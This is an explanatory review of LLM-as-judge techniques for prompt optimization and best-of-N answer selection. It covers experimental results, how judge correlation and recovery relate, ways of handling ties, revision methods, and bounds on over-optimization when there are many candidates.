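The 16 tasks came from BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning questions. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, judged the duels and carried out the final evaluation. PDO was compared with SPO, two standard instructions (to think step by step, and to plan before solving the problem) and no prompt. Each result is an average over ten runs, on questions not used to select prompts.

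PDO had the highest accuracy on 13 of the 16 tasks. Its largest leads were on Tracking-7, where the model follows seven objects as people swap them (64.1% against 54.3% for the next best method), and on Web of Lies (94.2% against 86.1%). Several other leads were under one percentage point.

The table shows two of the successes and all three failures. For the last column, Wu and colleagues chose prompts from the same pools by their accuracy on questions with known answers, so the difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much the judge's mistakes lowered accuracy.

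| Task | No prompt | Best competing method | PDO, chosen by the judge | PDO, chosen with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies | 76.6% | 86.1% | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| Tracking-5 | 69.5% | 72.5% | 79.6% | 84.7% |
| Geometric | 43.4% | 65.0% | 59.8% | 71.2% |
| Logical-7 | 73.9% | 75.0% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Salient | 69.8% | 70.9% | 68.1% | 69.5% |

The failures have different causes. On Logical-7 and Salient, even the prompt chosen using known answers did slightly worse than no prompt, so a better judge could hardly have helped. On Geometric, the pool contained much better prompts than the one the judge chose.

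The second set of experiments used MS MARCO, a collection of questions that people typed into Bing, with human-written answers. Each run started with 50 prompts. Llama 3.3 measured success by comparing the final answers with the human ones and rating the final answers from 1 to 5.

Within a few rounds, PDO's leading prompt scored higher than the median prompt on all four types of question. This is evidence that PDO chose better than chance, since a random pick would fail to beat the median half the time. PDO's leading prompt also overtook SPO's.

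Double Thompson Sampling needed fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random. On questions asking for a description, its leading prompt scored 4.52 after five rounds, while random pairing's scored 4.48 after fifteen. On numeric questions, Double Thompson Sampling reached 4.00 after five rounds, and random pairing reached the same score after fifteen. The advantage was smallest for questions about entities, where the final scores were 4.48 for Double Thompson Sampling and 4.44 for random pairing.

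Wu and colleagues also tested whether comparing answers works better than rating them one at a time. They gave two judge models the same 50 prompts for each of the four question types. The prompt chosen by comparison scored higher than the one chosen by average rating in seven of the eight cases.

### The failure on Geometric

In the Geometric task, a model has to name the shape that a string of drawing commands produces. To find out why PDO did badly on it, Wu and colleagues fixed a pool of 20 prompts and tracked the leader's true rank each round. For comparison, they ran the same algorithm with a judge that always picked the more accurate prompt.

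With the perfect judge, the optimizer found the best prompt by round 4. With Llama 3.3 as the judge, the leading prompt rose to second place on Tracking-7 and to between second and third on Web of Lies. On Geometric, it stayed at around sixth to eighth place even with more rounds.

The perfect judge had an unfair advantage, because it knew each prompt's overall accuracy. A judge that only reads answers will sometimes correctly favour the worse prompt, since even a bad prompt can produce the better answer to a particular query. The difference between the tasks is more informative, and it matches how often the judge picked the correct answer when the two prompts had led to different ones:

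| Judge | Geometric | Tracking-7 | Web of Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 98% | 99% |

On Geometric, Llama's verdicts were not much better than chance, probably because the judge had to recognise the correct shape, which was also what was so hard for the answering model. Using Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge instead fixed much of the problem, and PDO's prompts then outperformed SPO's at every number of judge calls tested.

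A stronger judge costs more, but only while the prompt is being selected. Wu and colleagues suggest that the winning prompt can then run on a cheaper model. For a task with many queries, a few hundred expensive judgments may be a small part of the total cost.

The judge also made errors when comparing reasoning. When both prompts gave the correct answer, it favoured the more accurate prompt less reliably than when only one did. Wu and colleagues tried giving these verdicts less weight, counting each as 0.7 of a win for the winner and 0.3 for the loser. In tests on six tasks, this generally led to better prompts sooner.

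### Testing for circularity

On MS MARCO, Llama both guided the search and scored the results, so the winning prompts might have scored well because of Llama's biases as a judge rather than because they were better. To check this, Wu and colleagues took ten random PDO prompts and ten random SPO prompts for the description questions, and had judges from other model families score the same saved answers.

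| Scoring model | PDO | SPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.68 | 4.50 | 0.18 |
| Mistral Large | 4.61 | 4.49 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 4.60 | 4.41 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.45 | 4.25 | 0.20 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 4.58 | 4.49 | 0.09 |

PDO stayed ahead with every judge, so the result does not depend on Llama alone. But its lead fell by half with the newest judge. The test also can't rule out a preference that all these models share.

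A small test with people addressed the first problem. Ten volunteers compared PDO's and SPO's answers to 20 questions where Llama had given the two answers different scores, without knowing which method had produced which answer. On average, 87% of the volunteers agreed with Llama. This supports the final scores, but the judge that gave them could see a correct answer, while the judge that decided the duels could not.

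### How many comparisons a small difference needs

Even a perfect judge of answers needs many queries to tell two similar prompts apart. Suppose one prompt succeeds on 70% of queries and another on 75%. If each runs on its own set of n queries, the standard error of the difference between their success rates is

SE = √[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n] = √(0.3975 / n).

A common rule is to trust a difference only if it is at least two standard errors. For a difference of five points, that requires 636 queries per prompt. Even then, the observed difference will by chance fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Reaching two standard errors four times out of five takes about 1,280 queries per prompt.

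Running both prompts on the same queries usually reduces the number, because an easy query helps both and a hard one hurts both. Let b be the share of queries on which only the better prompt succeeds, and c the share on which only the worse one does. Then

SE = √{[b + c − (b − c)²] / n}.

If b is 10% and c is 5%, 236 queries are enough for the difference between the prompts' success rates to equal two standard errors. If the prompts succeed independently of each other, pairing doesn't reduce the number of queries needed.

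Large differences are much easier to detect. Separating success rates of 70% and 85% takes only 60 queries per prompt, even without pairing. PDO can work with a few hundred duels partly because it only has to separate the best prompts from clearly worse ones. If it picks the worse of two nearly equal prompts, performance drops only slightly.

A judge's errors raise the number of queries further. Suppose the judge picks the correct answer with probability a when only one of the two is correct, and all other queries count as ties. The better prompt's expected lead then shrinks from b − c to (2a − 1)(b − c). With Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy of 87% on Geometric, a lead of five points would shrink to 3.7, and the paired comparison would need about 430 queries instead of 236. With Llama's 59%, the lead would shrink to 0.9 points, and the comparison would need about 7,400 queries. The tasks in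 BIG-bench Hard have at most 250 questions each, and PDO used only half of each task's questions for selection.

SPO's three queries per round are far too few to detect small improvements. If two prompts have success rates of 70% and 75% and their results are independent, the better prompt gets more of the three right in 37% of rounds, the worse one does in 27%, and they tie in the rest. In the online shop's final check, the team leader accepted 15 of B's 20 summaries and 9 of A's, and even that 30-point difference only just reaches two standard errors.

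### A later comparison and two related methods

SPO did well in Xiang and colleagues' own tests despite using so few queries. GPT-4o-mini both answered and judged. Across five tests of reasoning and fact-checking, SPO raised the average score from 61.6 with no special prompt to 66.9. The best competing method, which unlike SPO used known answers, reached 66.6 and cost $4.51 per test, compared with $0.15 for SPO.

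SPO's success may depend more on the model that rewrites the prompts than on the judge. *UPA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the two roles separately in its own method, which also compares answers without using known correct ones. Using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the prompts raised the average score from 66.5 to 69.3. Using GPT-4o or Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge added at most 0.3 points.

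The result on Geometric was very different, perhaps because Llama's judgments on that task were so close to guessing. A judge that is already good enough for a task leaves little room for improvement. An average over five tests could also hide a larger effect on one of them.

The rule for choosing the winner still mattered. UPA builds a tree of prompts, in which each new prompt competes with the one it came from, and then holds a tournament among five finalists. Peng and colleagues also tried choosing the prompt with the highest win rate against its predecessor, but that rate can be high just because the predecessor was weak. With this rule, the average fell from 69.3 to 64.7.

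Peng and colleagues also reran PDO on the same five tests, with GPT-4o-mini answering. For SPO and for no prompt, they took the GPT-4o-mini scores from Xiang and colleagues, using the version of SPO in which GPT-4o rewrote the prompts. They then used the prompts from all three methods unchanged with newer models:

| Answering model | No prompt | SPO | PDO | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.6 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 69.3 |
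| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.9 | 84.1 | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86.2 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 87.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 90.7 | 91.4 |

PDO's gain over no prompt fell from 5.9 points with GPT-4o-mini to 0.7 with GPT-5 and 0.1 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Searching with the newer models might have found prompts that suited them better. But these models were also right far more often without a special prompt, so they had less room to improve.

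An earlier method, described in *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024), adapted the judge's criteria to each query. GPT-4 Turbo selected criteria that suited the query, or invented new ones, and averaged its scores on them. For a question about the latest news, one criterion could be whether the answer says that the model's knowledge is out of date. A search then used the scores and the judge's comments to improve the answering model's system prompt (its standing instructions for all queries) and its set of example answers.

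This search raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average rating from 4.14 to 4.55 out of 5 and Mistral 7B Instruct's from 3.66 to 4.06. When fixed criteria replaced the adaptive ones, Mistral's rating rose only to 4.02 or 3.86, depending on which part of the search used them. The example answers contributed more than the system prompt. Another version of GPT-4 Turbo gave the final ratings, so the gains could partly reflect biases that the two versions share. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic scores can be imprecise and say they checked the resulting prompts by hand.

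*Reward-Agnostic Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes RATTPO, a method for image generators that gives good and bad examples to the models that write the prompts rather than to the judge. One model sees the highest-scoring earlier attempts and proposes new versions of a user's request. A second model sees a random selection of good and bad attempts with their scores and writes a short hint about what raises the score. After a set number of rounds, the method keeps the highest-scoring prompt.

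The scores came from several reward models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash acting as a judge, and the same procedure worked with all of them without retraining. The procedure needed up to 3.5 times fewer attempts than other search methods. However, Kim and colleagues measured success with the same scores the search was trying to raise. The experiment shows that a model can learn from scored examples what a judge rewards, but it gives no independent evidence that people would prefer the images.

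## Choosing among answers to one query: a test with GPT-5 as judge

A judge choosing among answers to one query usually scores each answer only once, so a single error can decide the result. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tests this kind of choice on 5,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

Each query had four candidate answers. Two came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same prompt, one from the same model with a different system prompt, and one from the larger Llama 405B. According to Landesberg, GPT-5 rated each answer on its own, from 0 to 100, for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, without explaining its rating. The highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. The judge saw no labelled examples, so the experiment tests only how well a judge selects answers.

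The judge picked the best answer for only 31.6% of queries, compared with 25% by chance. Its recovery was 21.0%, meaning its choices achieved about a fifth of what perfect choices would have gained over random ones. Yet its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, and Landesberg notes that teams often take such a figure as a sign that a judge is safe to use.

### Where the scores came from

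Landesberg took the reference scores from an earlier dataset without describing how they were produced. The dataset appears to be the one used in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which has almost the same number of Chatbot Arena queries and a matching set of five systems. In that paper, GPT-5 supplied the reference scores. The recovery of 21.0% therefore probably measures agreement with GPT-5, which may differ from agreement with people.

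It is also doubtful that GPT-5 was the judge. One paper names a version of GPT-5 as the judge, and the other names the same version as the source of the reference scores. If both are right, GPT-5 rated the same answers twice, and the agreement between its two sets of scores should be far higher than 0.47. The project's software page, also titled *Causal Judge Evaluation*, names GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reports the same about the public sample of the data.

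Two of Landesberg's other results also suggest that the main judge was weaker than GPT-5. In a test against GPT-5.2's scores, GPT-4.1-nano had an overall correlation of 0.49 and a within-query correlation of 0.29, almost the same as the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27. In a separate test, GPT-5 rated answers to 40 queries and its recovery was 79.8%. The main result is therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-5 selects answers, but it still helps explain how a judge can have a decent correlation and make poor choices.

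Selection was also weak when the reference was whether an answer was correct, so doubtful reference scores don't fully explain the problem. On Landesberg's set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, recovery was 30%.

### Separating the query from the answer

Some queries get good answers from every model, and others get poor ones. A judge that notices this will have a decent overall correlation even if it cannot tell the answers to any one query apart. Suppose the online shop has two summaries of each of two chats:

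| Chat | Summary | Judge's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel | First | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Late parcel | Second | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Cancelled order | First | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Cancelled order | Second | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Across the four summaries, the correlation between score and quality is 0.97. But the judge can't help choose between the two summaries of each chat, because it gives both the same score.

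Landesberg separates the two effects by splitting every score into the average for its query and a remainder. For answer i to a given query, let Jᵢ be the judge's score and Rᵢ the reference score:

Jᵢ = J̄ + uᵢ and Rᵢ = R̄ + vᵢ.

The average J̄ is the same for every answer to the query, so only the remainder uᵢ affects which answer has the highest score. The within-query correlation is the correlation between the remainders u and v, taken over all queries. Here it was 0.27.

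Differences between query averages made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. These figures show where the overall correlation came from:

0.47 ≈ √(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 ≈ 0.41 + 0.06.

The 0.53 is the correlation between the query averages needed for the parts to add up to 0.47. The remainders contributed only 0.06 of that total, about an eighth.

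Obviously bad candidates also make a judge look better than it is. Landesberg included a fifth answer to each query, written by a model instructed to be unhelpful. Including this answer raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four. A test of a judge should therefore use candidates that are as similar to each other as those the judge will choose from in practice.

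The most realistic test in this respect used four answers per query, all from the same model and prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's, but its recovery was 2.2%. Because the test had only 24 queries, the true recovery could be much higher or lower.

Correcting the judge's scale does not solve the problem. Landesberg fitted corrections to the scores of five judges, keeping each judge's scores in the same order. On average, the corrections raised the overall correlation by 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 points.

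A judge that is weak at choosing individual answers may still be good enough to choose one prompt for a whole task. Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5's scores for 5% of the data to correct a cheap judge, then ranked five systems by their average corrected scores. They ordered 99% of the pairs of systems correctly. Two of the systems differed only in their prompts, but a third was the deliberately unhelpful one, which is easy to rank. Averaging did not remove consistent bias, and the unhelpful system's average corrected score was 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

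### Predicting recovery from the correlation

If scores and quality follow normal distributions, recovery equals the within-query correlation. To see why, measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The quality of each answer is then

Rᵢ = ρJᵢ + √(1 − ρ²) Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is the part of the quality that the judge's score does not reflect. It averages zero and is independent of the score. The judge picks the answer with the highest J, so the Z of the chosen answer also averages zero, and the expected quality of the choice is

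E[R of the chosen answer] = ρ × E[highest J].

A perfect judge would achieve E[highest R]. This equals E[highest J], since J and R have the same distribution, and a random choice would achieve zero on average. Recovery is therefore

ρ × E[highest J] / E[highest R] = ρ.

The best of four answers is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing with a judge whose within-query correlation is 0.27 would gain 0.28 standard deviations, or 27% of the gain from always choosing the best answer.

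The rule fits Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 of the queries fairly well:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-query correlation | Recovery | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% | 60.7% |

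GPT-5.2's lead may partly reflect its similarity to GPT-5, the probable source of the reference scores.

The rule works less well when quality is far from normally distributed or there are only two candidates. On 300 queries from RewardBench 2, where most answers are simply right or wrong, the within-query correlation was 0.63 and recovery was 86.7%. On 300 pairs from HelpSteer2, a set of human-rated answers, the correlation was 0.62 and recovery was 49.5%. It is therefore safer to have people score all the candidates for a sample of queries and measure recovery directly. This takes a large sample. With reference scores for about 500 queries, Landesberg's 95% interval for recovery ran from 17% to 29%.

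### Ties and near misses

In the main experiment, recovery was 21%, less than the 27% the rule predicts. Ties are one possible reason. Landesberg gives the example of four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect judge picks the first, but if a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality drops to 0.74.

The example also shows that most of the ranking matters little. Suppose a judge ranks the 0.70 answer first, the 0.90 answer second and the others in the right order. It gets five of the six pairs right but chooses an answer worth 0.70, which is worse than a random choice would be on average.

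In the main experiment, the judge gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same query, compared with 16.1% for the reference. It used only about 20 different scores, although the scale allowed much finer distinctions. In the public sample, Sood found that 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 0.85.

In Landesberg's calculations with a fixed amount of random error, recovery fell from 57.6% with a continuous scale to 54.9% with 20 possible scores and 40.8% with five. But ties cannot fully explain the gap between correlation and recovery. Claude Sonnet 4 gave equal scores to 59.7% of pairs, yet its recovery was higher than its correlation predicts.

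Repeating the ratings removed most ties but improved the choices only slightly. On 500 queries, a single rating per answer left a tie for first place 99% of the time. Averaging five ratings per answer reduced this to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Landesberg calculated that repeating the ratings only for the top two answers, and only when their scores are close, would reach 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per query instead of 20.

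Many ties occur because the judge cannot detect a difference. Sood examined 49 pairs of answers to the same query. The judge tied on 23 pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26. It was right on all 18 pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but on only four of the remaining eight. Fifteen of the 49 pairs compared two system prompts for the same model. The judge tied on nine of these and was right on four of the other six, but six pairs are far too few to show whether it can choose between prompts.

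A judge can also help identify which queries need a person's attention. Landesberg asked the judge for a range of plausible scores as well as a single score, then assumed the best answer could be chosen for a quarter of the queries. Selecting the queries with the widest ranges achieved 26% of the possible improvement over selecting them at random. Selecting those with the smallest gap between the top two scores achieved only 5%, because that gap was nearly always zero.

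### Rating answers or comparing them

When a judge gives two answers the same rating, you can ask it directly which is better. Landesberg had the judge compare 7,000 pairs this way. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the ratings had tied but the reference preferred one answer, the comparison nearly always produced a winner, and that winner was correct 78.5% of the time.

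The 61.2% recovery figure is too optimistic for ordinary use, because 500 of the pairs match a normal answer with a deliberately unhelpful one. These pairs are easy to judge, and their large differences in quality give them more weight in the figure than their 7% share of the pairs. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test, in which the judge compared every pair among four answers:

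| Test | Judge named by Landesberg | Recovery with ratings | Recovery with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| 3,741 queries with four answers, many pairs missing | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 queries with four answers, all pairs | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| 40 queries with four answers, all pairs | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

In the last two tests, comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as ratings and led to worse choices. The samples were small, but the results don't justify using the extra tokens.

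The uncertainty about which model was the judge also matters here. If GPT-4.1-nano gave the ratings in the first two tests and GPT-5 made the comparisons, much of the improvement may have come from the stronger model. That would explain why GPT-5's ratings did so much better in the last test.

A judge that does well on pairs may do worse on a larger set. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which are models that search for evidence and report on it. The judges did worse when they had to pick a verified run from a set that also held four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with one flawed run at a time. This is unsurprising. If a judge's errors are independent and it prefers the good candidate to any one flawed candidate 80% of the time, it will prefer the good candidate to all of five flawed ones only 33% of the time.

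Wu and colleagues usually chose better prompts with comparisons than with ratings, but they combined verdicts over many queries, so one wrong comparison did less harm. For a single query, a few comparisons decide the result, so it is best to test both comparisons and ratings on the candidate answers.

### Better results with criteria for each question

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports much more encouraging results. The study used 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. One criterion might be that the answer mentions the side effects of iron supplements. Two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote up to 40 answers to each question. A judge, either GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-30B, read the rubric and rated every answer from 0 to 100.

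A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the chosen answers on each criterion separately. Selection beat a single answer in all 32 combinations of model, judge, subject and number of answers. Single answers averaged between 26 and 55 points, and selection raised scores by an average of 7.8 points with four answers and 17.2 with 40.

These gains are not directly comparable with Landesberg's 21.0%, which is a share of the possible improvement. A gain of 7.8 points could be a large or small share, depending on how much the answers differed. The growth of the gain from four answers to 40 is easier to interpret. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 40 answers is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, 2.1 times as far as the best of four. The measured gain grew by a factor of 2.2, as one would expect if the judge was about equally reliable in both cases. Other experiments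 with many candidates have had worse results.

The rubrics probably explain much of the success. Landesberg's judge had four general criteria for every query, while these judges had a list of what each answer should contain. However, the grader used the same list, so the judge had the exact criteria by which its choices would be graded. Using a separate grader prevents a judge from marking its own choices, but it does not show whether the rubric leaves out something that matters to people. GPT-OSS-20B and the grader also belong to the same family and may share some errors.

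Few users have a rubric for every query. The online shop could write a single rubric for the whole task, requiring each summary to give the problem, what the agent did and what remains to be done. That rubric couldn't include details specific to one chat, such as the £18 refund, so it would probably help less than the rubrics in this study.

### Accurate judgments and useful judgments

In separate experiments where judges supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues also found that more accurate judgments are not always more useful. They compared models trained with a "true" or "false" judgment on each criterion to models trained with a rating from 0 to 10 on each.

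Training with ratings produced better models than training with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in 7 of 8 when GPT-OSS-20B was the judge. Yet this judge's ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings, measured against the combined judgments of three stronger models. Ratings probably led to better models because they produced fewer ties. A model learns from differences in reward between answers to the same question, so it learns nothing when all the answers receive the same reward. Choosing among answers also depends on such differences, but the study did not compare the two formats for that purpose.

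Many of the differences between the trained models were small, such as 0.158 versus 0.164 on a medical test. The accuracy measures for ratings and verdicts also differ slightly, because only a rating can be partly right. The experiments are therefore better evidence that accuracy and usefulness can diverge than that ratings are always preferable.

Asking for the verdict before the explanation produced the best model in 12 of 16 settings, perhaps because a mistaken explanation can mislead a weak judge. Assessing all criteria in one call saved money but reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early and in the middle of the list.

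### Selecting without a verdict

The method in *REAR* also selects the best of several answers, but it does not ask a judge for a verdict. It uses the answering model's own token probabilities to measure how well each answer fits a stated preference. For example, a user might want enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislike games. Leaving aside a possible discount for later tokens, the score is

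log P(answer | query) + λ [log P(answer | query, preference) − log P(answer | query)].

The bracketed term is large if stating the preference makes the answer more likely. Setting λ above 1 gives the preference more weight than the model would normally give it, and the researchers mostly used λ = 20.

In a test with explicitly stated preferences, single answers from Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.0. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the score to 69.0 with the same model as the judge and to 74.1 with *REAR*. *REAR*'s lead over the judge grew when about 1,000 tokens of other conversation separated the preference from the question. Single answers then scored 13.3, the judge's choices 16.0 and *REAR*'s 29.9. On a test with more varied and detailed instructions, the judge and *REAR* scored almost the same, at 76.1 and 76.3.

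A 7-billion-parameter model is a weak judge, so the comparison does not show that *REAR* would beat a strong one. The method also needs token probabilities and a relevant preference stated in words, and the gains vanished when the preference was unrelated. Labelled examples could perhaps replace the stated preference, but the experiments did not test this.

### Revising instead of selecting

Unlike selection, revision can produce an answer better than any of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a single round of feedback. The judge read the rubric and chose up to three general faults from a fixed list, such as missing steps in the reasoning. In a second call, without the rubric, the judge turned those faults into specific advice, and the answering model used it to rewrite its answer. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Qwen3-30B's advice helped more than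 GPT-OSS-20B's every time.

Judging unfinished answers was less reliable. After each line, the judge picked the most promising partial answers for the model to continue. With the largest number of continuations, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's medical score from 26.4 to as much as 52.3. But Llama-3.1-8B's scientific answers scored 55.1 without the judge's guidance and at most 54.8 with it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, combine selection and revision, using an accepted and a rejected answer to the same query:

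1. The model writes five answers, and a trained reward model scores them.
2. The answering model compares the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and explains why one is better.
3. It turns this explanation into suggestions and writes five new answers.
4. The best and worst answers so far become the next pair, and the process repeats.

After two rounds of revision, the method picks the highest-scoring of all 15 answers. A GPT-4 evaluator preferred this answer to the best of 30 independent answers in 65.2% of comparisons, and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. Counting only answers understates the method's compute, since the critiques and suggestions also take model calls. The method also raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's accuracy from 66.4% to 71.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the results did not depend on an evaluator's preferences.

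Li and colleagues also tested revision without the rejected answer. For a model without preference training, scores rose less from the second round onwards. For models that already had such training, this kind of revision improved scores little. This is some of the most direct evidence that a rejected example is useful, although Li and colleagues used the same reward model to choose the pairs and to measure the improvement.

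Revision has to be repeated for every query, so the total computation grows with use. Li and colleagues estimate that their method uses 9.3 petaFLOPs (quadrillion calculations) per query, compared with 72,840 to train a 70-billion-parameter model on preferences. At that rate, revision has used more computation than training after about 7,800 queries. It suits a changing task or a modest number of queries better than a fixed task with many.

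The answering model must also be able to use criticism. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its own critiques in this method, its scores fell from round to round. But it improved in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, where a separate judge wrote the advice. A small model may therefore be able to follow good advice even if it cannot find the faults in an answer itself.

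## What happens as the number of candidates grows

More candidates give a judge more good options, but also more chances to make a mistake. Suppose the online shop uses one prompt to generate N summaries of the same chat. On average, 20% of the summaries are good, 79% are mediocre, and 1% invent a refund so convincingly that the judge gives them its top score. The judge ranks the others correctly.

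| Summaries (N) | Chance that at least one invents a refund | Chance that the judge picks a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 4 | 4% | 57% |
| 16 | 15% | 83% |
| 64 | 47% | 53% |
| 256 | 92% | 8% |

The middle column is 1 − 0.99ᴺ and the last is 0.99ᴺ − 0.79ᴺ, which peaks at N = 14. By then the pool nearly always contains a good summary, so adding more mostly increases the risk of an invented refund. The judge's score for the winner keeps rising as N grows, so the shop could not detect this over-optimisation from the scores.

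The damage comes entirely from the judge's errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model ranks every answer correctly, no other reward model can do better at best-of-N. An imperfect judge may also do no harm until there are many candidates. When Zhang and colleagues gave their judges a rubric for each question, the gains were still growing at 40 answers.

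### Coverage and regret

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal source of answers. Their result depends on coverage, which measures how readily the model produces the answers that the ideal source would give. If π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and π\*(y) is its probability under the ideal source, then

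C = average of π\*(y) / π(y), over answers y from the ideal source.

For example, suppose the model answers correctly 5% of the time, and the ideal source gives the same correct answers but no wrong ones. Each correct answer is then 20 times as likely under the ideal source, so C = 20. A low C means good coverage.

The result also depends on the reward error ε², the average squared difference between the judge's score and the true quality of the model's answers. Regret is the gap in average true quality between the ideal source and the chosen answers. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues prove that

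regret ≤ C / N + √(N ε²).

The first term shrinks as N grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term grows because the judge has more opportunities to pick an answer it overrates. With C = 20 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.56 for 40 candidates, 0.24 for 250 and 0.51 for 2,500. The bound omits constants that would change these numbers, so only the shape of the curve is meaningful.

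The second term depends on N because best-of-N can select a rare answer up to N times as often as it appears in a single sample. In the shop's example, suppose the judge scores a summary with an invented refund at 1 when its true quality is 0, and makes no other errors. The average squared error over all summaries is only 0.01, but with 100 summaries, the judge picks one with an invented refund 63% of the time. A judge with a low average error can therefore still be unsafe for choosing among many answers.

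The bound is a worst case, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N does get this much worse. Even with the best possible N, best-of-N can only guarantee a regret of about (C ε²)^(1/3), while the lowest regret any method can guarantee is about √(C ε²). With the same C and ε, these are 0.13 and 0.04.

### A more cautious way to select

To reach this limit, Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which draws the winner at random but favours high scores. An answer's chance of selection is proportional to

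weight(y) = max{0, (score(y) − λ) / β}.

The user sets β, and the method finds the λ that makes the weights average 1. Suppose five answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.6 and the weights are 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0, so the top two answers have chances of 60% and 40%. With β = 0.4, λ is 0.2 and the chances are 35%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 10%. A larger β makes the method more cautious because small differences between scores affect the chances less.

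This rule limits how much one mistaken score can matter. If the maximum score is 1, β is 0.1 and λ stays at 0.6, no weight can exceed 4. Summaries with invented refunds make up 1% of the shop's summaries, so they would be chosen about 4% of the time at most, even in a very large pool. The proven regret of about √(C ε²) does not increase with N. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which users rarely know, so they have to tune β.

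Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, MMLU's multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, and the competition problems in MATH. They used trained reward models, not general judges. The table shows how much selection changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, compared with a single answer. Best-of-N chose among 8,192 answers.

| Test | Reward model | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
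|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | ARMO, 7 billion parameters | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU | OASST | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU | ARMO | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH | OASST | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH | ARMO | +21.7% | +26.7% |

On GSM8K, best-of-N with the smallest reward model did worse than not selecting at all, and the cautious method prevented this. The margins of error were about one point on GSM8K but four to six on the other tests, so most of the remaining differences could be due to chance. The larger reward model still gave substantial gains with thousands of candidates, so the quality of the reward model mattered more than the selection rule.

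The comparison also favours the cautious method, because the researchers tuned β but fixed N at 8,192. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that best-of-N with a well-chosen N mostly either beat the cautious method in those experiments or matched it with fewer candidates. Block worked on both papers.

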